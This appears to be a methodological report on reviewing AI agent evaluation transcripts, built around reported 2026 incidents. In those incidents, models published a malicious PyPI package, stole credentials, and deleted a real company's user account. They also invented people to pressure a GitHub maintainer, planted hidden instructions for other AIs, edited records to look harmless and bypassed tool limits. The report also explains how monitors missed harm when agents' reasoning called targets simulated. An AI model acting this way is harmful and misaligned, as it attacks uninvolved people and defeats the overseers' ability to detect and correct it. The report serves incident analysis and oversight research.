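Scanners help only once someone knows what questions to ask. Reading random transcripts can suggest new questions, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them, and even a sample of one run in ten would have missed all six about half the time. Anthropic's earlier practice of reviewing only a sample could therefore easily have missed them, even with a perfect scanner.

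Strategic sampling selects runs that look unusual, to make finding a problem more likely. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling runs that hit a limit, had many tool errors, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Kirgis and colleagues applied the approach to TAU-bench's airline tasks, starting with those that almost every agent failed and those on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used models to regrade the runs, then checked each task themselves, and found faults in 25 of the 50.

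The January incident would also have stood out. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent tried to abandon its task eight times and stopped only when its budget ran out. A reviewer who routinely read runs that exhausted their budgets would have had a fair chance of finding it. The method fails when a harmful run looks normal, for example because the agent finishes its task on the wrong company's server.

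Clustering means grouping similar transcripts without first choosing a behaviour to look for. Software can do this by turning a summary of each transcript into a list of numbers and grouping transcripts whose numbers are close, and people can do it by hand on a smaller scale. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and sorted the anomalies into groups. Two groups matched well-known measurement problems. A third, unrelated to measuring ability, consisted of runs in which competent work hid an unacceptable risk.

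A single break-in is too rare to form a cluster, but a fault in the test environment can affect hundreds of runs, so it can be much easier to find than the rare harm it allows. If the environment has an open internet connection, for example, many agents may load outside web pages without doing harm, and a cluster of those transcripts would show the reviewer that the sandbox is not sealed. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 running the official TAU-bench agent before they found, through log analysis, that it came with examples taken from the test itself.

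## Establishing what a flagged run did and to whom

A scanner's flag shows only that a transcript probably describes harm. Someone then has to read the run and work out what the agent did, whether it worked and whose systems it touched. Anthropic's accounts of its incidents, from 30 July and 9 September 2026, answer much the same questions about each run. A reviewer could take them in this order:

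1. Find the agent's first contact with anything outside the test environment. A reply from an outside machine is better evidence than a request, which may never have left the sandbox.
2. List every outside system the agent contacted from then on, including any it only scanned.
3. Decide whether each attempt worked, going by what the system sent back and not by what the agent wrote about it.
4. Record what the agent read, copied, changed, deleted or left behind.
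5. Identify the owner of each system.
6. Look for people the agent affected without targeting them, such as customers whose details were in a database.
7. Note what could still be active, such as accounts, scripts, published files and stolen passwords.

Step 3 should allow three answers, "worked", "failed" and "unknown". Suppose the agent that looked up a gardening book had also tried to log in to the library's staff page. If the page sent back a list of borrowers, the attempt worked, and if it sent back an error, the attempt failed. If the connection timed out, the reviewer should write "unknown", because the request may still have arrived.

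The record should include failed attempts, because they can still affect people. In a July evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic said the attack did not succeed, so a record of only successful attacks would omit the maintainer.

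### A package that ran on 15 systems

Mythos 5 was also the model that published the malicious package on PyPI. It was trying to break into a fictional company whose staff, according to a document in the exercise, would install a package of that name. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* calls this a supply-chain story, meaning that the attack travels through software that other people install. Anthropic divides the run of 1,881 actions into these main periods:

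| Actions | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers in order to open a PyPI account |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and briefly tried to get money |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which outside machines installed |
| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company |
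| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second malicious package until the session timed out |

The agent was online for more than 1,300 actions before it published anything. A reviewer who started reading at the publication would miss its dealings with email providers and phone-number services and its attempts to raise money. Anthropic reported in July that those attempts failed, and added in September that the agent had tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. Anthropic does not say whose credentials they were. If they belonged to a real person or company, the owner needs to know that the agent tried to use them, even though it got no money.

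The agent published three versions of the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. One was a security vendor's scanner, which leaked its access credentials during the installation. The agent then used those credentials to get into the vendor's live database. The agent had no information about the vendor when it published the package, so a list of its intended targets would have omitted the most seriously affected organisation. Other people may have been affected through the vendor's database, but Anthropic does not say what it held or whose information the agent could see.

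The number of organisations involved is also unclear. Anthropic refers to 15 "hosts" and to 15 "third parties", but one company can run several scanners. A reviewer would have to trace each machine to its owner before counting the affected organisations.

The vendor could have seen its scanner run a malicious package and then send data out, but this would not be alarming by itself, since the scanner exists to run suspicious software. The vendor could also have seen someone log in to the database with the scanner's credentials. Those credentials were valid, so the vendor would have needed to notice that they were being used from the wrong place or for the wrong purpose.

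PyPI's removal of the package stopped only new downloads from the registry. The agent had sent the stolen credentials to a collection point it had set up, and they would have kept working until the vendor cancelled them. The agent had also opened an email account and a PyPI account, and a reviewer would need to check that someone had closed both.

### A real company with the fictional company's name

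Anthropic examined one of the four harmful runs most closely because it contained the most aggressive actions. In that run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. For the first 1,807 of its 2,074 actions, it attacked the intended target, as instructed. It then searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a live web application.

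The agent did the harm within about 150 actions. It downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, read user data and found secrets (passwords or keys that software uses to gain access). It then deleted a user account and copied users' chat histories. It lost access when the application's backend, which handles its data, stopped responding.

The shared name makes it hard to tell who owned the attacked machine. A reviewer who knew only the fictional company's name might mistake the attack for part of the exercise, as the agent did. The reliable check is to compare the machine's address with a list of the machines the evaluation partner built.

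The deletion is harder to establish than the downloads. Downloaded email addresses appear in the tool's output, but for an account deletion the transcript holds only the agent's request and the server's reply. Anthropic later paused a copy of the run and questioned the model, which replied that it had "likely actually deleted a user record". Anthropic states the deletion as a fact, although its overview mentions deleted "records" and its timeline mentions a single account. Only the affected company's database or backups could show exactly what was deleted.

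The agent counted 433 users, none of them connected to the test. Reading their chat histories may have exposed more about them than their email addresses did, since people discuss private matters in chats. The person whose account disappeared might have been the first to notice a problem, but would probably have assumed it was a technical fault.

The company could have seen a burst of requests, a bulk download, a missing account and then an outage. It could also have found unfamiliar user accounts. During the attack, the agent came across accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which suggests capture-the-flag testing. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. A reviewer can test this by searching all four transcripts for the creation of each account. If an account's creation appears in none of them, someone else's agent may have entered the same system.

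These signs are stronger than a single login with a correct password, so it is more surprising if nobody noticed them, although companies often treat an outage as a technical problem. Anthropic wrote at the end of its July post that "the affected organizations" had not detected the activity, but Anthropic had reached only two of the three organizations. It has not said which two, so outsiders cannot tell whether this company was one of them.

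### One system entered after a scan of 9,000

The incident involving Anthropic's internal research model began when the evaluation software shut down the target machine after 24 hours, which the model discovered at action 486. The model looked for the machine online, tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica. It then scanned the network around its old target and tried to break into neighbouring machines.

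A reviewer should record all roughly 9,000 targets that the agent scanned but cannot reasonably treat each as a break-in, because a scan may only check whether a machine responds. The reviewer needs a separate entry for each machine where the agent went further, for example by trying a password.

The agent got into one company's application partly by using credentials the company had left on a public page. It downloaded files and inserted the remote-control script. The company could have seen unusual requests to its database, a script it had not installed and perhaps a connection from that script to an unfamiliar machine. It would have learned little from the initial scan, because automated scanners probe public servers all the time.

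Finding the owner was difficult here for a different reason. The agent's target was on a public network, among machines that belonged to unrelated customers. An address on such a network usually leads a reviewer to the cloud provider that rents it out, and the provider may have reassigned it since the run. The agent came across a real company's name, but only after action 1100, more than 300 actions after it had started attacking neighbouring machines. At action 1238 it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

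Without that late passage, a reviewer might have missed the harm. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the transcript and found that the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor did not flag the agent's actions or their results. Anthropic suggests this may be because it is hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred.

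Anthropic's accounts do not mention the agent removing the script after it decided to stop, so a reviewer should assume that the script stayed in place until the owner removed it.

### Administrator access in January

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. Its attempts to abandon the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It then went online the same way the research model had and reached a machine belonging to an unrelated third party.

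Once it had administrator access, the agent collected more credentials and read personal information about one person associated with the organisation. It also changed the system's settings, which SecurityWeek describes as account settings, to make the machine easier to access. This change may matter more than anything the agent read, because it could have made the machine easier for other intruders to enter and could have stayed in place for the seven months before Anthropic found the run.

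The owner could have noticed the new settings at any time during those months by comparing them with an earlier copy. Few people do that without a reason, and an administrator who saw the change might assume a colleague had made it. The owner is even less likely to have noticed that the personal information had been read, since reading a file often leaves no visible change.

At action 904, the agent wrote that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and could be "random cloud instances". A reviewer who finds a remark like this should check who owned the machines, whatever the agent concluded afterwards. Anthropic has published timelines for the other three incidents but not for this one, which it has studied in less depth.

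### How the published facts changed

Anthropic published its first account six days after it had identified the three incidents. Irregular was still conducting its own investigation, as a spokesperson told Axios for *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's September assessment revised several facts, and a note added the next day corrected two more:

| Detail | 30 July | 9 September | 10 September |
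|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7's effect on the company's data | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows | Also deleted an account and copied chat histories | No change |
| Owners of the 15 systems | One was a security company | All were believed to be security vendors | No change |
| Time the package was online | Roughly one hour | About 90 minutes | Less than an hour |
| Systems the research model entered | One company's application | Several neighbouring systems | One |

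The deletion is the most important addition. Readers of the July description would have thought that Opus 4.7 had only taken information from the company. Restoring a deleted account requires different work from replacing stolen passwords, and the company might need backups that it keeps for only a limited time. Anthropic does not explain why it left the deletion out in July. It may not have read that part of the transcript closely, or it may have known about the deletion and omitted it to keep the summary short.

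The other two late changes went in the opposite direction. July's "roughly one hour" and single compromised application were both closer to the corrected facts than the corresponding details in the first version of the longer September report. The additional analysis had both removed and introduced errors. Anthropic does not say how either of the new errors arose.

Step 3 should prevent mistakes like the one about the research model. The agent had tried to get into several neighbouring systems and succeeded with one, so someone who counted attempts as successes would have written "several". Anthropic has corrected the number in its text, but the timeline on the same page still describes the model breaking into "neighboring hosts and their cloud accounts".

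How long the package was online is easier to get wrong from a transcript. The agent's log can show when the agent published the package and when it last saw it online, but the removal time is in the registry's records. Public records may also preserve an earlier version of the facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, on the Mythos 5 case, gives the time as about an hour, as Anthropic did in July. The difference is trivial here, but a similar entry based on what Anthropic said in July about Opus 4.7 would omit the deleted account.

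### Reading a run that lasted a day

In a run that lasts many hours, the important part can come almost anywhere. Mythos 5 reached the internet within the first 2% of its actions, while Opus 4.7 found the real company nearly 88% of the way through. A reviewer who sampled the first few hundred actions of each run would have found the open connection in Mythos 5's run and an apparently normal exercise in Opus 4.7's.

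An agent's reasoning can take longer to read than its actions. The research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, on whether the internet was real. That passage helps explain why the agent carried on but contains little about what the agent did to anyone. A reviewer who wants to find victims quickly can list the outside addresses and the replies first and read the reasoning later.

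When an agent's context is compacted, the summary may keep the fact that the agent obtained a password but drop where it came from. If the archive stores only the model's final context, the reviewer loses that detail too. The log should preserve the original entries from before each compaction, so that a reviewer can trace every password and address to where it first appeared.

In the Mythos 5 run, the second compaction came at about action 1690, after the agent had used the vendor's credentials and just as it was starting on another package. Anthropic found that almost none of the model's answers about whether it was affecting real systems acknowledged any real-world impact before this compaction, but about 40% did immediately afterwards. The compaction summary had evidently changed what the model took into account, which is a good reason for reviewers not to rely on such summaries.

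Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check this part of its account. They can follow the run action by action, count the failed attempts to open accounts and see whether Anthropic's quotations are fair. They can also examine the stretch between actions 560 and 1395, where Anthropic's timeline has no labels. That stretch makes up 44% of the run and may contain contacts with outside services that the summary does not mention.

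Anthropic said in July that it would lightly redact the text, which limits how well readers can identify the people and organisations involved. It said it could not release the other transcripts at that time without putting the affected organisations at risk, so readers have only Anthropic's account of what Opus 4.7 deleted and how many systems the research model entered.

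## Deciding what counts as a harm and how to count it

Once reviewers know what an agent did, they still have to decide whether it counts as harm. In September, after scanning 481 million transcripts, Anthropic reported no cases "of similar or worse severity" beyond its four break-ins. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers four kinds of less severe action by Claude models. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

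Anthropic used a serious break-in as its threshold in September and a much lower threshold in October. It had used yet another definition in a scan it reported on 31 August, which searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should be isolated from, and for faults in how staff had set up the sandboxes. Anthropic found that models had made use of some faulty set-ups, but found no compromise of outside systems. A search for escapes would not count a false tip to the police sent by a model that is allowed to browse the web, because that model hasn't escaped from anything.

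### Four kinds of lesser action

News accounts of the October report name three of the four kinds, and Search Engine Journal describes what appears to be the fourth:

- **Exploiting software flaws.** Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations.
- **Submitting forms.** An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
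- **Bypassing restrictions on public data.** Mythos 5 was working for a researcher at Anthropic when it learned that a state agency's dashboard gave every visitor an access token. It used one to query the agency's database without paying the fee.
- **Getting around limits on its own tools.** Several models used free link-shortening services to evade limits on the length of web addresses that some of Anthropic's tools accept. Anthropic had set the limits partly to block attacks that inject unwanted instructions.

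The university case is the hardest to reconcile with the September statement. Using a software flaw to run commands on a stranger's server is a break-in by most definitions, and the models in Anthropic's July incidents mostly used simpler methods. Anthropic's lower rating is still plausible, because the model seems to have used the flaw only to get the result that the public tool should have given it. But the university's security staff might well rank the case by what the model could do on their server.

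Others have disagreed with Anthropic about how serious these cases were. Ghaffary quotes the company as saying the cases it has identified "had minimal real-world impact", while the White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The Philadelphia police, who received the false homicide tip, found no unauthorised access. They still objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

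Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Engadget reports that the company stopped running some public evaluations, moved some to offline versions and rebuilt others so that their tasks no longer reach live websites. Anthropic also restricted its web fetch tool, which retrieves pages for the model, and built software to detect and block such behaviour automatically. The cutoff would not have prevented the state database case, because that arose in a researcher's ordinary use of the model, but the tool restrictions might have.

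### Five tests that disagree

A reviewer could use any of these tests to decide whether a run was harmful:

- **Lack of permission:** the agent did something that nobody entitled to allow it had allowed.
- **A bypassed restriction:** it got past a login, a fee, a usage limit or some other barrier.
- **A completed intrusion:** it gained access to a system or control over it.
- **Data exposed:** it saw or copied information that it should not have had.
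- **Measurable loss:** someone lost money, working time, data or a service.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare hospital waiting times. A health agency offers the figures to anyone who accepts a data-use agreement, which includes a promise not to republish them. The agent accepts the agreement in the researcher's name and downloads the file.

The agent had no authority to make that promise, so the run counts under the permission test. The restriction test is less clear, because the agent clicked the button as the agency intended, but the agency wanted a promise from a person and didn't get one. There was no intrusion, and the researcher could have obtained everything in the file by agreeing to the terms. Nobody has lost anything yet, though that could change if the researcher, who never saw the agreement, republishes the figures.

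The October cases divide the tests in other ways. These are judgments from the published accounts, and the organisations affected may know more:

| Case | Lacked permission? | Bypassed a restriction? | Completed an intrusion? | Exposed data? | Caused a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the university server | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least the script's code | None reported |
| False homicide tip | Arguable | No | No | No | Little, if any |
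| State agency's database | Yes | Yes, the fee | Arguable | No, anyone could pay for it | The unpaid fee |
| Link shorteners | Yes | Yes, Anthropic's own | No | No | None reported |
| Data-use agreement (invented) | Yes | Arguable | No | No | Not yet |

Under the loss test, the unpaid fee counts as a harm, but the university server may not. Anthropic's January break-in might not count either, unless the owner could show a cost. The test is a poor one for searching transcripts because they rarely show what an intrusion cost the victim.

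Permission is a better starting point, but the reviewer has to ask whose permission the agent needed. In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed not to log in or share personal information, but it was not forbidden to submit forms. It may have stayed within the letter of its instructions when it submitted a false tip, though the police had not agreed to receive invented tips. In another evaluation, the same model was instructed to stop before the final submission, and it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. This broke its instructions, even if the website accepted forms from anyone. A reviewer who checked only the developer's instructions or only the website's rules could miss one of these cases.

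A sensible approach is to search for actions the agent took without permission and record the answers to the other four tests for each run. The developer can then report how many runs meet each test, and readers can apply their own threshold. This takes more work because someone has to read many trivial unauthorised actions. But if the developer searches only for completed intrusions, it will have to scan all the transcripts again if a police department asks about false tips.

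### The UK AI Security Institute's 19 actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide what counted as harm in an evaluation that allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, using 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests.

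On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

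The alert depended partly on luck, because it came from the agent's use of Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without that traffic, AISI might have noticed the activity later or not at all. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI groups the most significant behaviour under four headings:

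- An agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented people to endorse the change and, when challenged in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.
- It sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code.
- It planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them.
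- An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left.

A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI says its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. However, a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code tested it in their own sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. This arguably counts as a success under the intrusion test. AISI's conclusion of no harm is still reasonable, because the tester had isolated the code in case it was malicious.

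AISI applied a version of the permission test to these runs, counting actions beyond the scope of the evaluation. A search for sandbox escapes would have found nothing, because the agents were allowed to be online and none tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. The agents had no explicit rules about how they could use the internet, as OpenAI notes in its own account of the case, so AISI's staff had to judge afterwards what the scope had been.

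In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no solution within its scope. This may explain some of the behaviour, but AISI says agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no classifiers. AISI says it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

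### From 10 of 122 to 9 of 43

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That gives each model a different rate:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The relevant count for Anthropic, which published its own assessment of the case on 23 October, is 9 of 43. It differs from AISI's 10 of 122 because it excludes other developers' models and any other Claude models, not because it defines harm more loosely. Finding no cases among the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if they behaved this way in 5% of runs, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 44 runs.

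Anthropic's assessment also gives a much higher rate, based on replays of the run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, according to Kumari. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Every replay began in the same situation, whereas the 21% includes runs that never reached a similar one. The replays are therefore better for comparing how models respond to the same situation, and the original runs show how often harm occurred across the whole test.

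In AISI's separate analysis, published the same day, Mythos 5 continued its attack even when AISI told it that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, and it often acknowledged the risk of harm before going ahead. None of the five tests covers whether an agent was warned or acknowledged the risk. A reviewer could record this information separately when assessing severity, since a model that continues after a clear warning is more worrying than one that makes a mistake, even if the victim's losses are the same.

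### Actions, runs, incidents and organisations

The number of actions depends on how finely a reviewer divides an agent's work. OpenAI says the first of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions included reusing a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, trying to recover accounts, trying to get around request limits, and registering accounts with outside network services. Another reviewer could easily count these as four actions. AISI says its 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) treats the whole affair as one incident.

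Runs are easier to count, but they don't show how many organisations were affected:

| Case | Harmful runs | Incidents | Organisations reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | 10 | 1 | GitHub and several other services |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | 1 | 1 | PyPI and the owners of 15 systems |
| The Hugging Face break-in | About 700 agents | 1 | Hugging Face and at least four other services |

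The Opus 4.7 incident involved four times as many runs as the malicious package, but the package reached more organisations. The most extreme case is the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them attacked the company. A list of incidents counts that attack once, the same as an attack by a single agent.

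The right unit depends on the purpose. A reviewer needs the number of runs to estimate how often a model misbehaves, and a list of organisations and people, including the project maintainers in AISI's case, to work out whom to contact. A developer can publish all the totals with little extra work, as long as it explains how it grouped the runs.

### Why the two rates are not comparable

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of its runs. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, about 1 in 23,500. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second, but most of that gap may come from what each organisation counted and which runs it included. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards in both cases, so a difference in safeguards doesn't explain the gap.

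AISI counted attempts, almost all of which failed, while Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to somebody's system. AISI's total would have been close to zero under Anthropic's test, with the stranger's sandbox as the main doubtful case. If Anthropic had used AISI's test, it would also have had to count failed attacks on outside systems and smaller unauthorised acts, which could only have raised its total, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

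AISI's 122 runs also come from the one evaluation that had set off an alarm, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 include many runs in which nothing had seemed wrong. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If that scan found nothing, adding those transcripts would reduce AISI's rate from 8.2% to about 0.025%, even though the agents' behaviour in July would be the same.

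The quality of the search also affects the measured rate. AISI's experts could examine 122 runs closely, while Anthropic relied on an agentic search of a much larger set. If both organisations missed some cases, Anthropic probably missed a larger share, which would make its measured rate too low.

AISI's own rate is also uncertain. For 10 cases in 122 runs, a standard calculation puts the underlying rate between about 4% and 14%, but it assumes that the runs were independent. AISI's were not, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub. One agent's decision to leave instructions may have turned several ordinary runs into harmful ones. The same problem affects Anthropic's six runs, in four of which the agent attacked the same company.

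The agents' situations differed as well. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, and most of the 141,006 runs may never have given them a reason to look beyond the exercise. When Anthropic later built a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation reflects real conditions, but these results suggest that the rate of 1 in 23,500 is low partly because few runs put a model in that position.

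## When the agent's reasoning or the log is misleading

Reviewers usually want to know why an agent caused harm, because the reason affects what needs fixing. If an agent attacked a real company only because it thought the company was simulated, a properly sealed sandbox might prevent a repeat. If it would have attacked anyway, the model itself needs fixing and could cause harm in other settings. In the 2026 incidents, the agents' written reasoning, which seems to explain their actions, misled both people and the AI models used as reviewers. In the Hugging Face case, some of the recorded results of the agents' actions were also false.

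### What a model writes and what it believes

On 30 July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to have attacked real targets while believing they were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

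The July explanation did not fit all of Opus 4.7's reasoning. The model wrote at action 1820 that it had found a real website, and at action 1863 that the site's users were real people, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A closer reading in July would probably have revealed the mismatch. Mythos 5 is the harder case because it repeatedly called its surroundings simulated, so a reviewer who read more of its reasoning would have found the same claim.

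Anthropic therefore tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it saw it without the rest of the run. It showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1% of all actions. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question the other 27%. (Three cases would be 1% of about 300 actions, and the run had 1,881, so Anthropic may have classified only some of them.)

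The two figures are not quite comparable. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original agent could carry on without considering it. The original agent had also been told it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to think any website it reached was simulated. The copies saw the results without that false instruction. Some of the gap may therefore come from the original agent's trust in its instructions rather than from bias.

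Mythos 5's own reasoning makes it more likely that its belief that the internet was simulated was biased. At action 81, it noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack and not okay, then concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated. It never tested this systematically, although it had hundreds of actions to do so.

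Questioning the model afterwards doesn't settle what it believed either. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, then fell to about 15% by action 250 and near zero by the time it published the package. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful.

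The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% when told that its answer was a private note. When it conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had none, so a reviewer who asked only the first question would have been misled.

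Reviewers can avoid some of this trouble by recording what the agent wrote separately from what they think it believed. If the agent wrote that PyPI was simulated, a reviewer can record that statement as a fact about the transcript, but needs other evidence to conclude that the agent believed it.

### Replaying the run with different evidence

Resampling is one source of such evidence. It means replaying a run from a chosen point to see whether the model would act differently. The researcher keeps the transcript up to that point, changes something in it, such as a tool result, and has the model continue many times. Another model then checks whether each continuation includes the harmful action. If the replay lasts for several actions, a Claude model makes up the tool results, so the replay doesn't use any real systems.

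If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often. Anthropic tested this at action 67, just before the model committed to uploading the package:

| Evidence in the replay | Wrote that the target might be real | Acted outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | About 11% | About 45% |
| Added signs that the internet was real | 88% | About 45% |
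| Added signs that it was simulated | Almost never | About 45% |

The added evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. The model carried on about as often when it acknowledged that the target might be real, which is the best reason to doubt the July explanation. Its stated belief did matter in the most extreme case, when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

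The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. The model took some action against the real company in about 69% of unchanged replays. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old barely changed the figure, to 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were only reading. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. These results fit Opus 4.7's written reasoning that the target was real but in scope. An agent's reasoning can be a fair guide to why it acted, but a reviewer can't use the reasoning alone to tell whether it is.

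Replays can also show whether a good outcome was typical. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A reviewer who read only the transcript would probably have thought the model safer than it was.

The method has several limits:

- The edits and made-up tool results may not resemble what the model would really have encountered.
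- A replay starts with the model's earlier actions already in the transcript, and it may continue badly partly because it has started badly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the permitted scope immediately before an action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%.
- Inserting text may change behaviour whatever the text says. A neutral sentence placed in the research model's reasoning raised the share of replays in which it stopped from 5.5% to 14%, though this could be chance.
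- Models graded the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions of a replay than in any single percentage.

Resampling also requires access to the model. Outside investigators could not resample the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

Anthropic also used tools that try to describe a model's internal activity in words. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, 44 showed an internal signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as inconclusive. The results agree with the replays but are not reliable enough to establish what a model knew.

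### When an AI reviewer accepts the agent's account

The reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer too. Anthropic tested its offline monitoring, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads the run and a second filter checks what it flags. The results differed sharply between the three incidents:

| Run | With the reasoning | Without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions flagged; incident probably missed | About 50% of actions flagged |
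| Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged | Not reported |
| Internal research model | Incident flagged | Incident probably missed |

The monitor had classified Mythos 5's actions as permitted because Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about fifty times as many actions.

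Reasoning is still worth monitoring, because it revealed the research model's break-in. A different Anthropic safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, had similar trouble with that run. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests this was because the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise.

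A reviewer therefore needs to read each run twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and follow up if either reading suggests harm. Runs where the two readings lead to different conclusions deserve particular attention, because the agent may have explained away something that looks harmful. The second reading takes less work because the transcript is shorter without the reasoning.

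The main unknown is how many false alarms this would produce. Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor flags harmless runs when it isn't given the reasoning. A monitor given only the actions might flag many ordinary capture-the-flag exercises. The monitor did not flag the attacks in the research model's run, which gives some reassurance, but one run isn't enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

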